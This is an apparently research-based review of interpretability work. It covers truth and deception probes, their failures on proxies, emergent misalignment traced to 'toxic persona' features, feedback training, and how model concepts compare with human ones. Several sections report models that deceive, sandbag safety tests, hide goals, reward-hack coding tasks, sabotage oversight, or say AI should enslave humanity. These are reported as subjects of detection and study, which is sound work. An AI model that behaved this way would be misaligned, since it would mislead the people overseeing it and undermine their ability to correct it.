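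The stored strengths matter as much as the correlation. If $v_s$ were only as long as $v_c$, the score would be $2c + 1.8s$, and the same method would classify every picture correctly. Logistic regression could also do better in the original case, because its training data include the pumpkins and blue basketballs, which the $v_c$ direction classifies correctly.

Random testing is a poor way to find cases where the concept and its proxy disagree. If they disagree in 0.1% of cases, 1,000 random test items have a $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%, chance of containing no disagreement. A 95% chance of including at least one requires roughly 3,000 items, and a single error among that many looks like a labelling mistake.

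### Truth probes and the word "not"

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers, known as probes, to tell from a model's activations whether a statement was true. Levinstein and Herrmann then showed that such probes could fail on negated statements. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) report in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that the probes misclassified even negated versions of statements from their own training data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) cites Marks and Tegmark's suggestion that the probes might have found features that only correlated with truth in the training data.

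Bürger and colleagues worked out the geometry in *Truth Is Universal* (2024). Let $\tau$ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $p$ be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Apart from an average for each group of statements, they modelled the activation as

$$\tau\,t_G + \tau p\,t_P$$

Here $t_G$ is a general truth direction and $t_P$ is one that depends on polarity. The product $\tau p$ is 1 if the statement would be true without any "not", and -1 otherwise. "Paris is not in Japan" is true, so $\tau = 1$, but $\tau p = -1$ because "Paris is in Japan" is false.

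If the training data contain only affirmative statements, $\tau$ and $\tau p$ are always equal, like basketballs and orange in Freiesleben's original case. The difference of means is $2(t_G + t_P)$. On a negated statement, if the two directions are at right angles, this probe gives a score of

$$2\tau\left(\|t_G\|^2 - \|t_P\|^2\right)$$

If $t_P$ is longer than $t_G$, the probe ranks negated statements backwards, even if it transfers well from cities to chemical elements. Adding an equal number of negated statements to the training data cancels $t_P$ and leaves $2t_G$. *Social Priors* (2026) reports that the general direction found with this model reached an AUROC of 1.0 on both affirmative and negated statements in Qwen3-32B.

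### From facts about whales to insider trading

Interest has since moved from true statements to deceptive models. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported some of the most impressive transfer so far. They showed a model the same simple factual statements under two instructions, to pretend to be honest or to pretend to be deceptive, and trained a probe to tell which instruction the model had received. They left out the last few tokens of each statement so that the probe could not learn from whether the statement was true or false.

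This probe then detected deception in very different settings, such as a model concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a safety test, with an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.999. A quirk of sentences about whales is very unlikely to explain that result.

The probe could still be detecting something other than deception. Natarajan and colleagues found that it often flagged innocent fiction. They also cite a 2024 investigation in which Levy concluded that probes trained on similar data were better at separating factual recall from other tasks, such as writing science fiction, than at separating lies from honesty. Fiction and lies both depart from factual recall, so a probe that detects this departure would flag many lies and also many stories.

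New data can also share incidental patterns with the training data. *Rift* (2026) describes a probe that was trained to detect lies about geography in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and then perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But the lies in all three subjects came from the same template, so changing the subject only tests whether the probe depends on geography. The paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template and that a stricter test would use a different format for the lies.

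### An ally, a rival and two labels that agree

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) built a game to show how little we may learn about a probe's meaning from its training data. The system prompt states a secret bit, for example that an access flag is set to 1. The user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the flag's value. A model that plays well tells an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with a letter, using a code that changes on every trial, so a probe for the true bit can't succeed just by detecting which letter comes next.

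Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma 2 9B on this game. The model gained 1 point for a true answer to an ally and lost 1 for a false one. It gained 1.5 points for a false answer to a rival and lost 2 for a true one. After training, it answered falsely on every rival trial in the evaluation.

A probe was trained only on ally trials to read the true bit from the activation just before the answer, then tested on rival trials. At the final layer, its average AUROC over three training runs was 0.006. Guessing would give 0.5, so the probe ranked the rival trials almost perfectly in reverse. The activation therefore still separated the two values of the bit, and the low score doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

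The training labels allow another explanation:

| Trial | True bit | Answer the game prescribes |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

On ally trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so labeling the trials by either one produces identical training data and identical probes. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. On rival trials the two properties are opposites, so the probe's AUROC as a truth detector and its AUROC as a detector of the prescribed answer add up to 1. A truth AUROC of 0.006 is therefore also an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer.

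When Jayabahu trained a new probe on both ally and rival trials, with the true bit as the label, the probe scored 1.000 on the same rival activations in all three runs. The true bit was therefore already readable from those activations. In four reward-trained models, the cosine between the old and new probes' directions at the final layer was only 0.53 to 0.59, so the new probe was not just the old one with its sign reversed.

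A probe can follow either of two aliased properties. In two other reward-trained models, which gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, the ally-only probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 as truth detectors. In the models where the final-layer probe failed, ally-only probes worked perfectly at some earlier layers. One possible reason, suggested by the basketball calculation, is that the model may store the true bit more strongly in its early layers and the answer it is about to give more strongly in its late ones.

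A related experiment shows that perfect accuracy on held-out ally trials is very weak evidence that a probe will work on rival trials. Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B differently worded instructions about how to treat rivals and trained a new ally-only probe for each wording. On rival trials, these probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. Jayabahu then froze one probe, trained with a reference wording, and applied it to the other 14 wordings, where it scored between 0.875 and 1.000. For one wording, the new probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986 on the same rival trials, although both had been perfectly accurate on that wording's held-out ally trials. Both probes used the same activations, so the difference came entirely from the probes and not from whether the model kept track of the truth under that wording.

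Freezing isn't always better. A probe trained on both kinds of trial with a stated bit fell to 0.282 when the model had to work out the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues, while probes trained on the new task reached 1.000.

Jayabahu cautions that the results come mainly from one simple game with one-token answers. The probe trained on both kinds of trial had about 700 examples instead of 350, so better labels may not explain all of the improvement. It also needed labelled examples of deception, which someone monitoring a model may not have if nobody has caught it lying. Because the prompt states the bit, the probe may be reading a stored copy of the prompt. Simple copying is less likely in the queue task, where the bit became readable only after layer 16, compared with layer 4 for a stated bit.

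A model doesn't necessarily use a bit that a probe can read. When Jayabahu steered the reward-trained Gemma model along the better probe's direction, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful at any strength tested. In a version of Gemma that lied because of an instruction, steering along the ally-only direction changed the answers more than steering along the better truth direction.

### Does one probe cover every kind of deception?

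If all lies shared one feature, a probe trained on a few kinds of lie could detect the rest. Natarajan and colleagues tested this by training about 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different pairs of honest and deceptive instructions. The choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance, and the choice of facts for 2.5%.

The standard pair, used by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, gave an average AUROC of 0.689 across ten sets of deceptive and honest responses. The best single alternative reached 0.721. Choosing the best probe separately for each set gave 0.797, but this is an upper bound because the researchers chose after seeing the results. They also built a new set for each of 16 kinds of deception. The probe designed for a given kind beat the standard one in 12 cases but ranked among the top three in only 8, so the probes were less specialised than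 their names suggest.

In one example from Natarajan and colleagues, the model played a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company's reputation, and an airline executive asked about software problems with the 737 MAX. The standard probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive. They suggest that the probe treats telling the truth as deceptive when the role requires a lie. In the ally trials of Jayabahu's game, and in most training data for truth probes, doing what the role requires means telling the truth.

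*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) found wide but incomplete transfer in Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers trained probes on five kinds of truth, including definitions, logic and facts about fictional worlds. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others, but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model abandons its own answer to agree with a user. A probe trained on all the data did well everywhere.

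Part of this failure seems to come from the training that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot. When Ying and colleagues repeated the test on pretrained versions of Llama, probes for factual truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies, compared with 0.62 and 0.59 on the corresponding chatbots.

Transfer can also work better in one direction than in the other. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared lies that Llama 3.1 70B was instructed to tell with lies it told because the situation gave it a reason to. Probes trained on the spontaneous lies scored 0.999 on the instructed ones, while the best probes trained on instructed lies scored 0.918 on the spontaneous ones. When a probe trained on instructed lies also had to distinguish made-up answers from omissions, it detected only 16% of the spontaneous fabrications. In the instructed data, the label comes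 from the instruction, so a probe can succeed by detecting the instruction, which is absent when the model lies spontaneously.

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for broad coverage. It collects 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources and labels each by whether the model says something it believes to be false. In most transcripts, a user asks a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?", and the model either replies honestly or lies.

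In two simulated environments, the best probes scored 0.987 and 0.980 at detecting AI agents that were secretly working on a side task. The strongest text-based monitors that saw only the agents' actions scored 0.977 and 0.976. For the three largest models, the probes kept improving with more training data, up to the full dataset.

In another experiment, two fine-tuned models each denied having a particular hidden goal. The denial was true for only one of them. A probe separated the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 0.995, although nothing in the text distinguished them, so it could not have relied on wording alone.

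The probe still worked less well on some models. Across eight models with hidden goals, its AUROC was above 0.90 for five, 0.81 and 0.83 for two, and 0.63 for one trained to do badly on maths problems. Hollinsworth and colleagues present evidence that this last model may not believe it has the goal unless it sees an example of its own behaviour. Comparing the probabilities a model gave to admitting and denying a lie worked about as well as the probe, with a median of 0.913 against 0.908. The training data were also largely artificial, and false alarms could be a problem in real use.

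The breadth of the training data can reconcile these findings. Probes trained on narrow data fail on unfamiliar kinds of deception, while those trained on broad data cover many kinds. But a probe that covers many kinds of deception doesn't show that the model has one feature for all of them. Suppose a model represents factual falsehoods along $v_1$ and sycophantic ones along a perpendicular direction, $v_2$. A probe trained only on factual falsehoods finds $v_1$ and performs at chance on sycophantic ones. A probe trained on both can use $v_1 + v_2$, which detects both kinds even if the model never adds the two directions.

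Some evidence suggests that "deception" can be a good label for what a broad probe detects without being a good label for any one feature in the model. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes limited to a single direction scored between 0.61 and 0.80 in four models, while three to five dimensions were enough to score above 0.90. Ying and colleagues found that steering along directions specific to one kind of truth made the model more confident in correct answers, while steering along the general direction made its performance slightly worse.

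### Tests that separate a concept from its proxies

An informative transfer test uses cases where the concept and a suspected proxy disagree. For the shop's classifier, a fleece sweater and a pair of knitted slippers are more informative than another thousand knitted sweaters. Such cases can be rare in ordinary data, so researchers usually have to construct them.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, built three tests of this kind for truth and deception probes:

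- To separate truth from likelihood, the prompt includes examples in which a scoring rule rewards wrong answers. The model then finds the false answer to the next question more likely than the true one.
- To separate truth from the beliefs of a character, the model plays someone who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, but has no instruction to say so.
- To separate truth from obedience, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks the instruction, and the wrong one, "[11]", follows it.

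The researchers examined eight existing probes, and all of them failed at least one of the three tests. After seeing how these probes failed, they designed a new linear probe that passed all three. Its training data combined elementary facts with examples in which the answer conflicts with an instruction, so its success on the obedience test is less surprising than its success on the other two. The new probe could still depend on a proxy that none of the tests covers.

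Disagreement cases also require researchers to decide which concept they mean. When a model plays a flat-earther and says that the Earth is flat, the statement contradicts what it says as an ordinary assistant but agrees with the character's beliefs. Von Klinski and colleagues count this as a lie because it exposes users to the same false claim. Someone interested in whether the model is sincere might count it as acting.

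Hollinsworth and colleagues ran into the same problem with a model they trained to recommend a fictional cloud provider to business customers but not to free users. Their probe detected the lie almost perfectly when the model falsely denied this goal to business customers, but it flagged only 2% of cases when the model gave the same denial to free users. If the model as a whole has the goal, the remaining cases are lies that the probe missed. But the researchers suggest that the character the model plays for free users may believe it has no such goal, so its denial would not be a lie.

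## What happens when training strengthens a different feature from the one intended?

Fine-tuning can strengthen a feature that gives the right answers on the training data but unwanted ones elsewhere. The best-studied case is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow fault becomes malicious on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. According to Nature Asia's summary of the version published in *Nature* in January 2026, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, such as that AI should enslave humanity, about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model.

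*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that rates like this change substantially when researchers score the same outputs with a different judge or threshold, and that they don't distinguish malice from a general loss of ability.

The training data didn't mention enslaving anyone or rule it out. Every example was code, so "write insecure code" and "harm the user" predicted the same answers. Similarly, the true bit and the prescribed answer matched on the ally trials of Jayabahu's game.

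### Finding the strengthened features

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, searched for the features behind the change. They first showed that fine-tuning GPT-4o on incorrect advice about health, law or car maintenance made it broadly misaligned, as insecure code had, while correct advice on the same subjects did not.

They then trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's middle layer. They used pretraining text, because they expected the important features to have formed in pretraining. The search had four steps:

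1. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that might elicit misaligned answers, such as a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. For each latent, they computed the change in average activity, $\Delta_i = \bar{f}_i^{\,\text{fine-tuned}} - \bar{f}_i^{\,\text{original}}$.
2. They ranked the latents by $\Delta_i$, averaged over nine misaligned models, and kept the top 1,000.
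3. They steered the original model with each of these and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving at most 10% of answers incoherent. Subtracting these latents reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.
4. They read the texts that activated the ten latents most strongly and labelled them.

Latent number 10 in the ranking, labelled "toxic persona", had the strongest effect. The labels were not used to choose the ten latents, so a misleading label could not have biased the selection.

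The change in this latent's activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones that Wang and colleagues examined. When they mixed good and bad examples in a dataset of 6,000, the latent was already noticeably more active with 5% bad examples, while the misalignment score was still 0%. Misalignment appeared only when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad.

Wang and colleagues knew which latent to watch because they had seen the misbehaviour. To make the test harder, they repeated the ranking on the fine-tuning data, without the 44 prompts. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents still ranked in the top 100. Someone reading those 100 labels might have become suspicious, but would not have known which latents affected behaviour.

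The misalignment was easy to reverse. After 35 steps of fine-tuning on secure code (about 120 examples), the model trained on insecure code had a misalignment score of 0.1%. The same number of steps on correct health advice lowered the score to 0.5%. However, the model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so the health advice had mostly suppressed the spread of misalignment to other subjects.

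### What does the "toxic persona" latent mean?

The label fits the texts reasonably well. In pretraining documents, the latent is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chat data, it is active on jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's restrictions), especially those that tell the model to play a character. Steering GPT-4o with the latent makes the model answer like a comic-book villain.

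"Malice" would be a worse label because the latent is active on villains' lines in fiction, which novelists write without being malicious. Six of the other nine latents involve sarcasm, satire or something similar. One is most active on long passages of satirical bad advice, whose author means the opposite of what the text recommends. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthened features for both satire and sincere harm, which people treat as very different things.

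The latent also doesn't explain all the effects of fine-tuning. Steering with it made GPT-4o recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase factual errors, even though the researchers had trained the models to give incorrect advice. The "sarcasm/satire" latent could cause such errors, but no single latent reproduced any fine-tuned model's full pattern of misbehaviour.

Evidence from crosscoders also counts against a single persona feature. Jiralerspong and Bricken compared three directions with each of the crosscoder's 131,072 directions for Llama: the sycophancy direction they transferred from Llama to Qwen, one for an evil persona, and one for a hallucinating persona (which makes things up). The highest cosine similarity was 0.38 for the sycophantic persona, 0.35 for the evil one and 0.26 for the hallucinating one.

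At a cosine of 0.38 (an angle of about 68 degrees), the best single latent accounts for only $0.38^2$, or 14%, of the persona direction's squared length. This is still far above chance, since the best match among 131,072 random directions in Llama's 4,096-dimensional activation space would have a cosine of about 0.07. The persona directions therefore seem to be mixtures of several latents, or to include material that has little to do with the persona, as differences of means often do. The result comes from a different model, so it is not direct evidence about GPT-4o's toxic persona latent.

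Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, ran a similar comparison on misaligned models. They modified the crosscoder to focus on what fine-tuning changed. In versions of Llama and Qwen fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations, they found one main misalignment latent and a second that controlled refusals. Steering the original models with the main latent made them misaligned too.

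In the Qwen model trained on financial advice, the main latent had a cosine similarity of only about 0.17 with an "evil" persona direction, although no other latent came closer. Kassem and colleagues also labelled this latent "toxic persona", but the texts that activated it included cryptocurrency speculation and sexual role-play. When they trained a larger dictionary, about six latents replaced it, each linked to a different harmful behaviour. The number of "persona features" therefore depends partly on dictionary size.

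### Tracing the features to web documents

If these features formed in pretraining, particular kinds of text should activate them. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) looked for such texts using four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Fine-tuning on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security produced misalignment rates between 17% and 35%. Versions trained on good answers to the same kinds of question stayed below 0.5%. The researchers compared the two versions to cancel out changes due only to the subject.

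From the latents that changed most, the researchers selected 126 whose labels looked relevant, such as "jailbreak persona" or "sarcasm". Of these, 25 (20%) caused misalignment when used for steering. Latents drawn at random from the same pool almost never did, so the labels were useful hints, but they usually failed to predict the effect of steering. The strongest latent, in Gemma 3 27B, was active on requests for an "uncensored" or "evil" assistant. Steering with it produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with 35% for fine-tuning.

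The researchers then ranked a million web documents by how active each of 23 latents was on them. The top documents included fan pages about villains, stories of domination, mocking political blog posts, and first-person accounts of abuse. A latent that is active on both a victim's account and a villain's boasts seems to track coercion as a subject rather than the character of someone who coerces.

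These rankings show which texts activate a latent, but not which texts created it. The models' developers haven't published their pretraining data, so Vetter and colleagues used a similar public collection, and they couldn't afford to repeat pretraining without the suspect documents. They did test whether the documents could cause misalignment through fine-tuning:

- Fine-tuning on a latent's top 1,000 documents made that latent more active in 21 of 23 cases, but the models' answers often just resembled web text.
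- Rewriting documents for three of the latents as questions and answers, with their content and tone preserved, didn't help much. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that was incoherent 32% of the time.
- Having GPT-4o mini write new questions and answers inspired by the documents worked better. Misalignment reached 10.8% with 5% incoherence.

The content mattered. In Gemma 3, questions and answers inspired by these documents gave a misalignment rate of 10.4%, compared with 4.0% for ones inspired by random documents. The form also mattered, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the question-and-answer format from that of a language model's writing style.

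The first result also weakens the case for using these latents as an early warning. A persona latent can become more active without the model becoming coherently misaligned, so a rise like the one Wang and colleagues saw at 5% bad data is a reason to investigate, but not enough to conclude that the model is misaligned.

### Why does the change spread?

Wang and colleagues argue that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, some of them bad. Strengthening a bad character makes the faulty answers in the fine-tuning data more likely, which reduces the training error. The model then also shows the character's other habits when it responds on other subjects.

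A simplified calculation shows what this explanation has to assume. Suppose the model treats an answer as coming from a careful assistant with probability 98%, a villain with probability 1%, or a kind but careless programmer with probability 1%. The assistant writes insecure code 2% of the time and the other two do so 50% of the time. After two insecure answers, the probabilities are proportional to

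$$0.98 \times 0.02^2, \qquad 0.01 \times 0.5^2, \qquad 0.01 \times 0.5^2,$$

or about 7%, 46% and 46%. More insecure code will soon rule out the assistant, but it can never separate the villain from the careless programmer. The persona explanation therefore needs a reason for fine-tuning to favour the villain. Perhaps villains are more common in pretraining text, or the examples contain signs of intent.

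The rival explanation is that general harmfulness is simpler to learn than harmfulness in one subject. A model that gives bad answers only about medicine has to detect medical questions and behave differently on them. A model that gives bad answers to everything can skip that step, and if all the training questions are medical, it is never penalised for doing so. Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026), a blog summary of research, reports that the general solution had a lower training error and withstood disturbances better than the narrow one. These results would directly support the explanation, but the account is second-hand.

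There is better evidence that different kinds of bad data share a mechanism. Soligo and colleagues found in 2025 that models fine-tuned on different bad advice had similar "misalignment directions", computed as differences of means, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. In ablation tests recounted in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), removing the direction from the activations at every layer cut one model's misalignment rate from 17% to 0.25%. Removing it only from what fine-tuning had added to the model cut the rate only to 13%. The misalignment apparently depends on the direction, but the rest of the model can still produce it from other changes fine-tuning made.

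*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) found something similar in the weights. Its experiments removed weights linked to one kind of harmful data before fine-tuning, which reduced emergent misalignment even when the fine-tuning data came from another harmful domain. Both results are consistent with either a general "harmful answer" mechanism or a persona that many kinds of bad data strengthen.

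Li, Dai and colleagues dispute both explanations in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026). Using the model *before* fine-tuning, they measured the distance from each of 822 test prompts' activations to the average activation for the fine-tuning prompts. The further away a prompt was, the less evil the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models that were only prompted to play an evil character did not show this pattern. This is good evidence against a complete switch of character, which should affect distant prompts as much as near ones.

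They also found that the shared direction isn't shared by everything:

| Model | Fine-tuning datasets compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes written as code | −0.12 |

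The third row is the strangest because the "unpopular tastes" data express harmless preferences, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Yet the direction from the model trained on them is very close to the one from bad medical advice. Putting the same tastes into code removes the similarity. "Misalignment direction" may therefore be another label that describes only part of what the direction tracks, and the rest may be the chat format. In another test, ablating the insecure-code direction from the Olmo model trained on medical advice made that model *more* misaligned.

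The distance measure has weaknesses too. In the three advice datasets, prompts close to the training data were also more open-ended, which gives a model more opportunity to produce evil answers. Li and colleagues ruled this out as an explanation for the insecure code result. A language model assigned the evilness scores, and its ratings correlated only moderately with human ratings, at about 0.6. Finally, distance predicts where misalignment will appear but doesn't identify the features that produce it.

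*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) offers a fourth account, that fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep characters apart. Harmful fine-tuning made four families of models give more all-or-nothing answers and respond less consistently when playing the same character. In Qwen3-235B, the activations for different characters also spread over fewer dimensions. This account concerns all the characters, so it can be true even if one bad character gets stronger.

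The steering results are the strongest evidence here. Adding a direction to the original model was enough to make it misaligned, in GPT-4o and in several open models, so fine-tuning didn't have to create the harmful behaviour from nothing. It is much less certain that the features fine-tuning strengthened together represent a character. Simplicity could also be why fine-tuning strengthens a broad persona, in which case the first two explanations would both be right.

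### Does training on feedback strengthen the intended preference?

Developers often train language models on human feedback. Usually a second model, the reward model, learns to score answers the way people did, and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2024) examined whether the patterns a model learns this way match the preferences behind the feedback in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*.

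In their main experiment, they trained three small models to write positive film reviews. In place of a reward model, they used a list of words that people had rated from −4 to 4. The reward for a text was the sum of its words' ratings, divided by 5 and capped at ±10. They then ran SAEs on the five layers that training had changed most and trained a probe to estimate from the latents how positive each word was.

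The estimates matched the word list only weakly. The rank correlation was 0.09 for Pythia-160m, the only statistically significant result, and 0.04 and 0.02 for the other two models. The probe got the sign right for 76–82% of positive words and 84–92% of negative ones. It got the sign wrong for "precious", which people had rated 2.7 and the probe estimated at −0.81. The probe was more accurate on words that the model generated often, so the model may not have learned the preference as it applies to rare words. A poor probe could also explain the errors.

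In two further tasks, Marks and colleagues trained models to prefer helpful answers or toxic ones, and the probes separated good from bad examples with at least 99.8% accuracy. This is weak evidence about what feedback training did, because the researchers made the examples by rewriting texts to be better or worse, and a model might well represent that difference before it has received any feedback. A probe on the original model would have been the natural comparison.

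Their ablation test addresses the question more directly. The researchers used GPT-4 to pick out latents whose descriptions seemed related to the film review task, then set those latents to zero. The average reward fell from 1.95 to 1.69 in one model and from 2.07 to 1.96 in another, and stayed at 1.43 in the third. The models evidently relied on other features for most of their reward.

Feedback training can go wrong if the learned pattern differs from the reward, or if the reward differs from what people want. This experiment examined only the first problem. The film review reward adds up scores for individual words, so it largely ignores how they combine. Even a model that learned it perfectly would have a feature for cheerful vocabulary, which a researcher could easily mislabel "positive opinion".

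In later experiments, Wang and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3-mini with graders that rewarded incorrect answers, and the model became broadly misaligned. Because a reward is a single number and contains far less information than a written example of a bad answer, they took this result as a sign that the training drew on something the model already represented. The model's step-by-step reasoning sometimes included references to playing a "bad boy" character.

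They also trained a model that learned to cheat on real coding tasks, a case closer to what could happen by accident. It scored 0% on the main misalignment test but became more prone to deception and to sabotaging oversight, and its toxic persona latent was more active. Vetter and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Jørgenvåg and colleagues in which even harmless-looking rewards amplified emergent misalignment. A developer who checked only whether the reward looked reasonable could miss such a problem.

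## How closely do language models' concepts resemble people's?

Language models group everyday things much as people do. They match people less well on finer judgements, such as how typical penguins are of birds, and on associations with words like "justice". Most of this evidence concerns relations, one of the three ways a feature can match a concept. Labels and probes mainly test whether a feature is active on the right cases, and steering tests whether changing it has the right effect. Researchers have tested relations with methods borrowed from cognitive science.

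### Comparing a model with a person

The human data come from experiments in which people rate how similar two things are or how typical an item is of its category, or list the properties that a word brings to mind. Other experiments use a scanner to record people's brain activity while they look at pictures or listen to stories. Researchers can test a model's behaviour by asking it the questions people were asked, or test its internal representations by measuring distances between its activations. These two methods can give different results for the same model.

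A person's ratings and a model's activations have no units in common. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) gets around this by comparing relations between items instead of the items themselves. For every pair of items $i$ and $j$, the researcher computes how far apart they are for the model, often as

$$D_{ij} = 1 - \cos(h_i, h_j)$$

where $h_i$ is the activation for item $i$. She makes the same kind of list from people's judgements and correlates the two. For example, with three items there are three pairs:

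| Pair | People's rating of difference (0–10) | Model's distance |
|---|---|---|
| Dog and wolf | 2 | 0.1 |
| Dog and chair | 8 | 0.6 |
| Wolf and chair | 9 | 0.5 |

The ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two columns is 0.95, because both put the animals close together and the chair far away. But people think the dog is a little closer to the chair than the wolf is, and the model puts them in the opposite order, so the rank correlation, which uses only the order of the values, is 0.5. In larger studies too, big differences between categories can produce a high correlation even if the model gets the details within each category wrong.

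RSA also doesn't compare individual features. Rotating all the activations the same way leaves every cosine between them unchanged, but turns each number in an activation into a different mixture of the original numbers. Two systems with quite different features can therefore have identical distances between their activations, so a high RSA score doesn't confirm that any particular feature is labeled correctly.

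A correlation with human data is hard to interpret without knowing how well people agree with one another. Suppose two groups of people rate the same items, and each group's average is the true value $t$ plus independent noise of the same size. If the two averages correlate at 0.81, a model that correlates at 0.78 with one group predicts its ratings nearly as well as the other group does. If the averages correlate at 0.97, a model with the same score does clearly worse than the other group. Researchers call this human-to-human correlation the ceiling, although a model can in principle exceed it. A model that knew $t$ exactly would correlate at $\sqrt{0.81} = 0.9$ with either group, because only the human ratings would be noisy.

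### Where models and people agree

*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence for a match. The researchers wanted activations for concepts rather than words, since a word like "bat" can mean two things, so they gave Llama 3 70B a reverse dictionary task. The model read example descriptions paired with their words, then a new description such as "Earth's natural satellite", and had to supply the word. With 24 examples, it gave the exact word 89% of the time. The researchers used the activations it formed from the descriptions, so this is a test of internal representations.

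The distances between these activations predicted several kinds of human judgement. On SimLex-999, a set of word pairs that people had rated for similarity, the rank correlation with those ratings was 0.78, compared with 0.46 for FastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed list of numbers. The activations also predicted the category people had chosen, such as animals or food, for 91% of objects.

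A harder test used sets of three pictures from which people had picked the odd one out. The model's distances predicted their choice 52.4% of the time. Guessing would give 33.3% and the ceiling was 67.7%, so the model got about 56% of the way from one to the other. It erred most often when people had chosen by colour or texture.

Xu and colleagues also tested whether the activations contain scales, such as speed and size. A cheetah, for example, is near the top of the animals for speed but about average for size. Researchers commonly read a scale from vectors by drawing a line from "slow" to "fast" and measuring how far along it each animal lies. Earlier researchers had recovered some human ratings from word vectors like FastText's. The Llama activations did better on most of the 52 scales tested, with a median correlation of 0.82 with people's ratings. They did worst on the age of clothing.

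Finally, the researchers used the activations to predict the brain activity of three people looking at pictures of objects. They fitted a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation to the response of each small region of the brain. The predictions worked across much of the visual system, especially in areas that respond to categories such as faces and places. This is weaker evidence of a match than it sounds, because a fitted sum, like a linear probe, shows only that the information can be read from the activation.

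Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, studied individual neurons in three Pythia models. For each concept, they collected 400 sentences about it and 1,000 about other things, and tested how well each neuron's activity separated the two. They called a neuron an "expert" on the concept if its average precision was at least 0.5; an uninformative neuron would score about 0.29. They counted two concepts as similar for the model if they shared many experts.

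Across 1,000 word pairs, this overlap had a rank correlation with people's similarity ratings of 0.70 in the smallest model and 0.79 in the largest. Agreement between people was 0.84. The models also showed some hierarchy. Of the neurons that were experts on all of "dog", "cat", "horse" and "cheetah", 42% were also experts on "animal". The figure was below 1% when the researchers paired "animal" with random concepts such as "jacket" and "liver".

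These numbers are impressive for such a simple method, but they may partly reflect words that occur together. A sentence about cats may well mention dogs, so the same neurons would pass the tests for both concepts. The test may also be too easy. The smallest model has only 70 million parameters and averaged 27% on a set of standard benchmarks, yet it came fairly close to the human ceiling. Fedzechkina and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They also didn't activate or remove the neurons to test their effects. The match was best at the lowest threshold, where many experts are weak detectors, so it is a match between broad patterns of activity, and individual neurons could still be poor matches for the concepts.

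### Equal predictions from different structures

*Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (Hong, Shao and Feng, 2026) shows that a model's word ratings can predict brain activity as well as people's ratings do, even when the model organises meaning differently. One speaker told eight stories in Mandarin while a scanner recorded the magnetic fields of the speaker's brain. The researchers then scanned 22 listeners as they heard the recordings. Twenty other people and five language models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, rated the 766 nouns and verbs in the stories on ten dimensions, such as movement, space, emotion and animacy (how alive something is). The study's data on the models are therefore behavioural.

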